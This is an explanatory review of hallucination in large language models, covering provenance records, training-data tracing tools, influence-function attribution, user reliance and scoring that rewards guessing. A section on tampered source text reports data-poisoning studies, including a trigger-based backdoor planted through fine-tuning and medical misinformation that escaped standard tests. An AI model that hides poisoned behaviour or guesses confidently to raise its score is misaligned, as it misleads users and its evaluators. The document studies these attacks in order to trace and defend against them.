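# Data provenance, user trust and system design against hallucination in large language models

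## What hallucination, provenance and trust mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. They write fluently about almost any subject, but some of what they write is false, and it has the same even tone as the rest. Researchers and journalists call these false statements hallucinations. Several steps usually lead to harm from a hallucination. People collect the training text, decide which outputs to reward and design the screen, and then a reader believes the answer. Proposed remedies differ largely in which of these steps they would change.

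### How a model produces a sentence

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A whole sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ therefore has the probability

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

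where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, so that the model assigns this text as high a probability as possible. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, which in practice means minimizing the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. Later rounds of training turn the predictor into a chat assistant, largely by rewarding preferred answers, but the assistant still writes one token at a time.

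OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" is very probable because so many texts continue that way. After "Her birthday is", the name of a month is probable because a month often follows those words, whoever she is.

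The procedure also does not link the tokens it outputs to a source. Each training document changes the weights slightly, but the weights contain no record of which document caused which change.

The probabilities carry some information about truth. Calibration is agreement between stated or implied confidence and how often the answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining pushes models towards a weak form of it. But later training can disturb this agreement, and a person reading a chat window usually doesn't see the probabilities.

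### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. The definition includes both cases because a statement can be compared with the world or with that material.

A factuality error conflicts with established facts about the world. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude offered an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot abstained by declining to answer or saying it did not know.

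A model makes a faithfulness error when it misstates the documents it was given or goes beyond them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. A model summarizes an article about how the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but writes that the FDA rejected it.

In that case the summary is also false about the world. But an answer can have one fault without the other, as in an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The test document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the question is where, according to the document, the games took place. "Mars" is faithful to the document but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful. A checker that looks only at the document will accept "Mars" and reject "Paris", and a fact-checker will do the opposite.

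Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat factual correctness as a separate problem. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and someone asks it, after the Paris games, for the latest Summer Olympics, the answer "Tokyo" is out of date. It is not a hallucination on their definition, though, because it matches the training data. Separating the two is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Abstaining prevents fabrication without adding any knowledge, while stale knowledge calls for newer documents, so a single score for both would not show which remedy is working. But someone who acts on the answer is misled in either case and usually cannot find out what the training data contained, which is a good reason to keep the wider definition when the subject is users and their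 trust.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term for errors made without any expression of doubt, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things, and comparing them is risky without checking how each paper treated "I don't know".

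The term "hallucination" also has critics. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and reports the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for the truth, arguing that a language model's errors aren't lapses because it has no concern for truth in the first place.

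### Provenance of the data and provenance of the answer

Provenance is the record of where something came from, and with language models the word covers two quite different records.

Training-data provenance is the record of where a model's training text came from, who made it and how developers processed it. The record might show that a batch of obituaries came from a local newspaper's website under a certain licence, and that a filter then removed duplicates. It describes a collection of text and can be complete before anyone asks the model a question.

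Answer provenance is the link from a particular statement in an answer to the document it rests on or resembles. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support an answer from sources that contributed to it. If a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the page was in the training data. But the matching figure does not explain why the model gave that answer. Explaining that requires finding the training documents that contributed to the output, which training-data attribution methods try to estimate.

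Training documents that contributed to an answer are a poor substitute for sources that corroborate it. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods may flag training texts as influential even when their content is irrelevant to the answer. A lawyer with a machine-written document could use corroborating sources to confirm that it follows local law, and contributing sources to learn whose wording it borrows.

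An answer can also sound as if it has a source without giving one the reader can check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) imagine an assistant that answers a question about a deadline with "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Without a link, the reader can't tell from the answer whether the notice exists. In 368,644 recorded exchanges in which a user replied to something checkable, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers invoked research, reports or another outside authority, and 1.33% included a written web address.

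### One question, three histories

Suppose a user asks a model without a search tool for the birthday of a chemist few people have ever written about, and the model answers, "She was born on 12 March 1921." The model could have produced that answer in at least three different ways.

When a model states a person's birthday, it may be reproducing the correct date from an obituary in its training text, or a mistyped date from a genealogy page. If the training text didn't include the birthday, the model may have made up a plausible date, which has about a one in 365 chance of being the right day even if the year is known. *HALoGEN*, a 2025 study, sorts errors by a similar three-way scheme. In all three cases the sentence reads as if the date had been looked up, but it cites no source. A model can also fail to reproduce a correct date that was in its training text.

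Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because they appear often in training text. Birthdays of obscure people are harder, and Kalai and colleagues prove that error-free training text does not prevent mistakes about them. Their result is based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Repeating a question can expose some invented answers. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who asked only once would have seen a single date and had no reason to doubt it.

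Kim and colleagues test whether a model can access a fact by asking for it repeatedly in different words, without adding hints, and checking whether any version brings out the right answer. About ten rewordings are enough for stable results. If one version succeeds, the information was already accessible in the model. If none does, the fact may have been absent from the training text, or present but inaccessible, and the test cannot separate these possibilities. It also requires someone who already knows the right answer, and the person asking about the chemist doesn't.

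### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that they can depend on a system's answers, and reliance is the behavior of accepting those answers or acting on them. The two often occur together, but a tired clerk who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer, and a user who trusts it may check every line out of habit. They also require different measurements. Researchers can observe reliance, but Biswas and Lin warn that conversation records leave users' private beliefs largely unobserved.

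Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Users can fail at this by accepting wrong answers, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right ones, and a remedy for one failure can easily make the other worse.

For example, suppose a user asks a system 100 questions and it answers 70 correctly. The user accepts 90% of the answers, whether right or wrong. The designers then add a banner to every answer saying "AI can make mistakes." The user becomes warier and accepts only 60%, again whether right or wrong. Each cell below gives the count before the banner and then after it.

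| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right (70)** | 63 → 42 (appropriate) | 7 → 28 (a good answer lost) |
| **Answer is wrong (30)** | 27 → 18 (overreliance) | 3 → 12 (appropriate) |

Overreliance has fallen by a third, from 27 cases to 18, but the number of answers the user handles appropriately has also fallen, from 66 (63 + 3) to 54 (42 + 12). Reporting only overreliance would therefore make the banner look like a success. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and a cue lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount d, the share handled appropriately changes by (1 − p)d − pd, or −(2p − 1)d. This is a loss whenever the system is right more than half the time, and the loss grows as the system becomes more accurate.

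Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one often do different amounts of harm. The banner keeps the user from accepting nine wrong answers but leads them to reject 21 right ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That seems likely enough for a drug dose, but not for the date of a film.

A cue that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones helps the user far more. Suppose the user accepts 60 answers, as under the banner, but 54 of them are right and 6 wrong. The user then handles 78 answers appropriately, by accepting 54 right ones and rejecting 24 wrong ones.

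### The parts of a deployed system

People rarely use a bare model. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) begins with a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer they had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. The airline had no such rule and refused the refund, and a tribunal later held the airline liable. The customer's question can show what each part of a fuller system would do.

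On its own, the model can answer only from its weights, which reflect whatever its training text contained about fares at this airline or any other.

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model to answer from. Here it would place the airline's current policy page in the model's input. The model could then answer from the page or from its weights, and the customer cannot see which. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect the source from the internal activations of three open models. The classifiers distinguished the two sources with scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When a model drew on the wrong source, error rates rose by as much as 70%, though drawing on the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

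A checker may then inspect the draft. Claim-level verification splits an answer into single claims (that the airline has a bereavement fare, that a customer may claim it after the flight, that the limit is 90 days) and checks each one against evidence. Checking citation support is narrower and tests whether a cited document exists and contains what the answer attributes to it. The operator decides whether to delete a claim that fails, flag it or have the model rewrite the answer.

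The interface determines how much of this the user sees. It may display links to sources, or a confidence indicator, which is any label, percentage, highlight or phrase that shows the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. If the indicator is calibrated, about eight in ten of the answers marked "80%" are right.

The last part is the user, who sees only what is on the screen and accepts the answer, rejects it or checks the airline's own page. Many products leave out the checker, and some also leave out retrieval, so the user has to do all the checking.

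Four views of the remedy correspond roughly to these parts. Some researchers would start with the training data, so that developers know what went into a model and can trace false answers back to it. Others hold that models guess because training and testing reward guessing, and would change the scoring to reward models for abstaining when unsure. Engineers of retrieval and checking systems rely less on the model and want other parts of the system to supply and verify the facts. Interface designers want to give people better cues for judging an answer. A company could act on all four views at once, and their supporters disagree mainly about what each measure achieves. They dispute whether training data explains false answers well enough to predict them, and whether retrieval and citations remove errors or make them harder to notice by adding a credible source. They also disagree about whether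 sources and confidence indicators lead people to trust accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, whether people check answers at all, and who is harmed when they do not.

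## The view that errors should be traced to the training data

A model that gets an obscure chemist's birthday wrong may have copied an error, invented the date or failed to recall the correct one, and each error needs a different fix. If the model copied a mistyped date from a genealogy page, developers can delete the page before they train the next model. Deleting text doesn't prevent invented dates, so developers must instead teach the model to decline to answer or give it a document to read. If the training data included a correct obituary, the fault lies in how the model learned or recalled the date. It is often possible to tell these cases apart by searching the training text, but not from the answer alone.

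Supporters of provenance argue mainly that it lets developers trace errors to the training data. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications and concluded that nobody can trace data through an opaque system. When a developer withholds the training text, outsiders have nothing to trace. With the text and its history, developers can separate a bias that the model inherited from its sources from one that its design or training introduced. They can also trace misinformation to a flawed page. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) add in *Large Language Model Sourcing* that tracing outputs to their sources would also support accountability, by helping to settle whom to credit, pay or blame.

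Correcting a single answer also leaves the source of the error in place. The genealogy page will go into the next training set and affect answers to other questions about the chemist. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources. The training set may then contain a machine-written biography that repeats the wrong date, but not the genealogy page it came from.

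The argument about trust is that test scores do little to help users judge individual answers. A patient who asks about a rare drug learns little about whether the answer is right from the model's 90% score on a medical exam. Knowing whether the model's training text on that drug came from a regulator's leaflets or a web forum would give the patient some reason to believe or doubt the answer. The strength of that reason depends on how good the evidence is that the answer came from that text.

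Tracing an error to the training data helps the next model more than the current one. Hohensinner and colleagues note that there is still no general method for erasing wrongly ingested data from a trained model. A developer who finds the page behind an error can remove it from the training data, but must retrain the model or correct the answer another way.

### What a provenance record contains

Developers usually keep a provenance record as metadata. For the genealogy page, a good record would give the web address, the date of collection, the author and licence if known, every filter or edit the developers applied, and the stage of training that used the text. In a complicated pipeline, a provenance graph connects each version of a file to the step that produced it. Tracking versions matters because people edit datasets, and earlier copies can disappear.

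A record can also reveal tampering. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to check a document. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so if someone changes one digit of a birthday in the file, the code no longer matches. A signature shows who vouched for the file. Neither check establishes that the original birthday was correct.

Some researchers mark the text before training so that the model itself carries evidence of its sources. Pang and colleagues describe a framework called WASA, which trains a model to connect each data provider's text with a unique watermark. Another method adds invented facts to a document. If a model later reproduces those facts, it was very probably trained on that document. Both methods have to be in place before training, so they can't help with existing models, and a determined copier can often remove the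 marks. Adding invented facts also puts falsehoods into the training data, which is odd for a method meant to trace them, though an invented fact about an invented person probably does little harm.

### What developers disclose and what the law requires

The companies behind the leading models publish far less than such a record. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the secrecy to commercial motives. Legislators in Europe and California have tried to force some disclosure.

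The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The first part of the form covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. The third describes data processing, including how the provider respected limits on text mining and removed illegal content.

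The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents rather than this duty.

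Few developers complied before enforcement began. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They scored all five against a list of 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. Its entry for the form's question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

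Even a perfect score would show only that a provider had filled in the form well. The Act requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", mainly to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights. A reader trying to trace a false sentence in a model's output could learn from the summary that the developer had scraped the web, but not which page to check.

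California's law, AB 2013, has the same limit. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and when it was collected, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is contesting even this limited disclosure. On 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to suspend enforcement against the company, and by 28 November the court had not published a decision.

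Orr (2026) objects more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that a list of a dataset's contents does not reveal the practices, standards and rationales behind it. Two developers might list the same web crawl even though only one had filtered out amateur genealogy. Their summaries could look alike while their models made different mistakes.

### Searching the whole training text

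Tracing a model's sentence to its training data requires access to that data, which a few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI releases the full training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all of it. For the largest model it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace runs after the model has answered and does not change the answer, unlike retrieval, which supplies documents before the model answers.

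Liu and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an answer that contains the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool first finds the longest spans of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A span may not run past the end of a sentence, break a word, or lie inside a longer match. Comparing every possible span with 4.6 trillion tokens would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array.

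A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text. The index lists the starting positions of all suffixes in dictionary order, so every occurrence of a phrase is in one block. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. About 40 halvings are enough even at this scale.

The search also has to find where each match ends. The tool looks up the whole remainder of the answer, from "The space needle" onwards. The complete remainder isn't in the training data, so the search stops at the gap where it would have been. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be directly above or below that gap, and comparing the two neighbors shows that the match runs as far as "Fair,". The tool does this from every token of the answer at once. The match that begins one word later, at "space",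 ends at the same comma, so the tool discards it as part of the longer one.

An ordinary answer produces many matches, most of them stock phrases. OLMoTrace therefore scores each span by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ).

It keeps the spans with the lowest scores, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The measure favors spans that are long and contain rare words. For example, a span of five common words, each making up one token in a hundred, scores 10⁻¹⁰. A span of three rare words, each making up one token in a million, scores 10⁻¹⁸, so it is preferred even though it is shorter. When the team switched from span length alone to this measure, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 49% to 53%, as judged by GPT-4o.

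For each surviving span, the tool fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight and combines snippets from the same document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula, using the user's question plus the model's answer as the query. BM25 scores documents higher if they share words with the query, especially rare ones. The user can then open a document about the Space Needle, read the text around the match and often find the address of the original web page.

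In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and fetching took 4.46 seconds per answer. In the final version, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant, so a user who opens several will often find an irrelevant one.

### What a match leaves open

The main objection to this kind of tracing comes from its inventors, Liu and colleagues, who warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

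A match is weak evidence of cause because a model can learn a fact from many pages that word it differently, and the page with identical wording may have contributed very little. Some matches are coincidences. If a model writes "She was born on 12 March 1921" about the chemist, the matching page may well be about another woman.

A match also does not show that a statement is true, since false statements get copied too. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pretraining data, so ten matches may all be copies of one page. The matched words may also mean something else in context, for instance where a writer quotes a claim to refute it.

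Exact matching also misses reworded sources. A page that describes the Space Needle as "the centerpiece of Seattle's 1962 exposition" would not match the model's sentence, though the model could easily have learned the fact from it. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, addressed this problem for program code, where a model may keep a snippet's structure but rename its variables. Their system represents each snippet as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar code, and picks the 100 closest candidates. It then re-ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the model's output. Among 100,000 snippets with some names changed, it ranked the true source about as well as a standard plagiarism detector for 30-token fragments, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more.

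Gurioli and colleagues excluded code that does the same job in a different way, because such code may generalize over many sources and so have no single original to find. The same must be true of much of the prose that a model writes.

Defenders of tracing can accept all of this. A match is a lead, and narrowing 3.2 billion documents to a handful that a person can read is useful even if some of the leads are bad. A match can also show that a false claim was already on the web before the model repeated it. Showing that a particular page caused the answer requires evidence of what the model would have answered without that page.

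### Estimating which documents changed the answer

The direct way to test whether a training document caused an error is to delete the document, retrain the model and repeat the prompt. Doing this for each of billions of documents is infeasible. Training-data attribution methods are meant to estimate the result without retraining, and the classic one is the influence function.

Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) is high when the model finds example z improbable. Now give one example z slightly more weight in that average. The best weights shift in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Here ∇L is the gradient, which records how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. H is the Hessian, which records how each of those responses depends on all the other weights. For a query q, such as the wrong birthday, the loss then changes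 at the rate

I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A strongly negative value means giving z more weight makes the wrong birthday more probable. Deleting z removes its weight of 1/n, so the estimated change in the loss is −I(z, q)/n.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian in the formula has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to invert directly. TracIn, a method that needs less computation, drops the Hessian. It multiplies the two gradients at several points saved during training, then adds up the results. But each gradient has one number per weight, which takes up about 16 gigabytes for this model at two bytes each. Storing one for every document in OLMo's training data would take about 51 exabytes (51 billion gigabytes). Researchers therefore track only a small set of weights, or use a smaller model as a stand-in. Pang and colleagues cite one adapted method that worked for an 8-billion-weight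 model across 160 billion tokens, less than 4% of the number OLMo trained on.

Another problem is that the theory assumes training has reached the minimum of the loss, which Pang and colleagues note is often not true of language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, add that one document's effect is spread so thinly over billions of weights that noise can hide it.

One variant, CEA, seems particularly well suited to tracing false answers. A person first corrects the answer, and the method then subtracts a document's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the corrected one. Pages that only mention the chemist should affect both versions about equally, so the difference should be near zero, while a page that supports the wrong date should stand out.

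### Do the estimates beat a keyword search?

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested several attribution methods against simpler ones. They began with an established dataset of 285 facts, each with ten supporting examples among thousands of other training examples, and counted how many of the supporting examples each method ranked in its top 50. BM25, which doesn't use the model, easily beat every gradient method.

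Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, because the supporting examples share much of their wording with the questions. They built a harder test by changing half of the training examples for each of 20 entities so that the answer was consistently wrong. A model trained on false statements, such as that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada instead of Italy, also placed the death of Pietro Ferrero in Canada. These two statements share almost no words except the wrong country, so a keyword search has little to match. When a model reliably gave the planted answer to a question, they looked for the altered examples behind it. They also deleted each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained the model and counted how many planted answers survived.

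The table shows Jiao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The second and third columns give the share of relevant examples in the top 50.

| Method | Shared wording | Planted errors | Planted answers left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 87% | 31% | 27% |
| Rep-Sim (similarity of the model's internal representations) | 37% | 63% | 20% |
| Grad Sim (similarity of gradients) | 26% | 63% | 1% |
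| LESS (a gradient method designed for language models) | 4% | 49% | 23% |

Keyword search loses its lead when the wording no longer reveals the planted errors. Rep-Sim, which needs no gradients, then ties with the best gradient method, so finding those errors does not by itself justify computing gradients. The deletion test provides a stronger reason to compute them. Removing Grad Sim's choices eliminated almost all the planted answers, while removing Rep-Sim's left a fifth. This advantage varied across models and nearly vanished on the small Pythia 1B, where 12.7% of the planted answers remained with Grad Sim and 13.3% with Rep-Sim.

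On the original dataset, LESS had found only 4% of the supporting examples, while BM25 had found 87%. Yet when Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained the 8B model, correct answers fell to 29% for LESS and only to 39% for BM25. The examples that changed the model's answers were often not the ones that stated the fact. This experiment supports the distinction Worledge and colleagues draw between contributing and corroborating sources.

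The experiments are also small. Scoring 5,473 short examples for the 8B model took about three hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take 200 years on one processor, or ten weeks on a thousand. It would take even longer in practice, because real documents are much longer than these one-line facts.

### False and tampered source text

Models repeat false text that researchers plant in their training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on ordinary instructions plus a small set of examples with one false substitution, such as Na instead of Ag as the chemical symbol for silver, or Korea instead of Canada. The models gave the planted error in 78% to 87% of tests, and models trained on clean data never did. Jiao and colleagues kept half of the examples about each entity correct, and the 8B model gave planted answers to 44% of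 test questions, compared with 2% without that training. The 1B Pythia model reached only 9%, so the more capable model picked up the falsehoods more readily. *HALoGEN* and studies of how often facts occur in training text address the separate question of how often bad text explains the errors of ordinary models.

Li and colleagues also traced planted text back to its source. Their method, RepT, compares examples using the model's internal state just before it answers and the change to that state that would produce the answer. In one test, they planted training examples that taught the model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. For Llama 2, all ten of RepT's top-ranked examples were planted ones, while no rival method averaged more than about one in eight. But the conditions were favorable, because the fine-tuning set was small and the planted examples closely resembled one another.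 Falsehoods on the open web are more varied, and they enter during pretraining, among trillions of tokens.

An attacker may need very little false text to corrupt a model through its pretraining data. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced as little as one token in 100,000 of a pretraining corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced harmful medical statements more often but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

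Provenance records offer partial protection. If someone alters a file after its collection, the hash no longer matches. But an attacker can also publish false pages and wait for developers to collect them. The record will then be accurate, because the text did come from that address and nobody has changed it since. Once someone spots the falsehood, the developer can use the record to find and remove everything else from the same source.

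Alber and colleagues also tested a defense that needs no record of the training data. They checked the models' outputs against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease, and caught roughly nine in ten harmful passages. The check does not identify where the misinformation came from, so the source stays in the corpus and can affect the next model trained on it. But a hospital could use the check on a commercial model even if the developer does not disclose the training data.

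## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

Kalai and colleagues prove that removing every false page from the training text would not stop a model from inventing birthdays. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. The other half of their argument concerns what happens after pretraining. Developers know many ways to reduce hallucination, but they mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model that guesses gets a higher accuracy than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how tests score answers. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, whose models compete on these tests.

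### From writing text to judging it

The proof connects two tasks, writing valid statements and classifying statements as valid or invalid. A language model can be used as a classifier by checking the probability it assigns to a statement. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that classifies badly in this way must also write falsehoods. Statisticians already understand fairly well why classifiers make mistakes, so the connection lets them apply that knowledge to hallucination.

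All the plausible texts a model might write are either valid, in the set V, or errors, in the set E. The training text follows a probability distribution p and contains no errors. The trained model has a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.

Now give the model a judging test. Half of the test texts come from p, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The model counts as accepting a text if it would write that text with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise it counts as rejecting the text. Let mis be the share of test texts it misjudges. Theorem 1 of the paper then holds for any model:

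err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those texts occur under p.

This is true because the model writes each error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to mis.

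The model can also misjudge valid texts by giving them a probability of 1/|E| or less, which counts as rejecting them. If these texts make up a share s of the training distribution, they add s/2 to mis. Texts at or below this threshold must also make up about s of a calibrated model's own output, or at least s − δ if the model is somewhat miscalibrated. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

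Suppose, for example, that the training text gives the right date whenever it answers a birthday question but never mentions one particular chemist. A question about the chemist's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a lower bound on its error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

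A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model never produces the dates one would expect from the training text, so its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining discourages that way of avoiding errors. If a model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor would reduce the training loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it during training, which brings δ close to zero. Later training has to undo some of this, and Kalai and colleagues accept that an assistant that avoids hallucination should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

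### Facts that appear only once

The theorem doesn't specify how many facts a model will lack, and nobody can count them directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate such quantities. If a naturalist has caught 100 beetles, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, the singleton rate, sr, estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text.

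Kalai and colleagues apply this to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next. With N training examples, their Theorem 3 gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for sampling noise and shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in 100 million examples appear exactly once. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%".

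The guaranteed errors are on birthdays missing from the training text, not on those that appeared once and were forgotten. The singletons only indicate how many birthdays are missing. Kalai and colleagues prove the result by imagining that the true date of a missing birthday is drawn after training, since nothing in the training text bears on it. On average, no judge can do better than a coin flip on a date that has not yet been drawn. They also describe a learning method that memorizes every fact in the training text and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly sr, so the bound cannot be raised much. Later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the relation.

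The bound does not account for every hallucination. Models have often invented books and articles, even though few real titles should be singletons, since authors and libraries repeat them many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault is in the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it, shows the same fault in an extreme form. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it trains on.

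### Why accuracy favors a guess

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining still scores zero. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q − L(1 − q) points on average.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
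|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises a model's expected score when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9, so a model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 0 or 1 and abstain if it is 3. Without a penalty, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Examiners can create the same threshold without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) of a point for abstaining.

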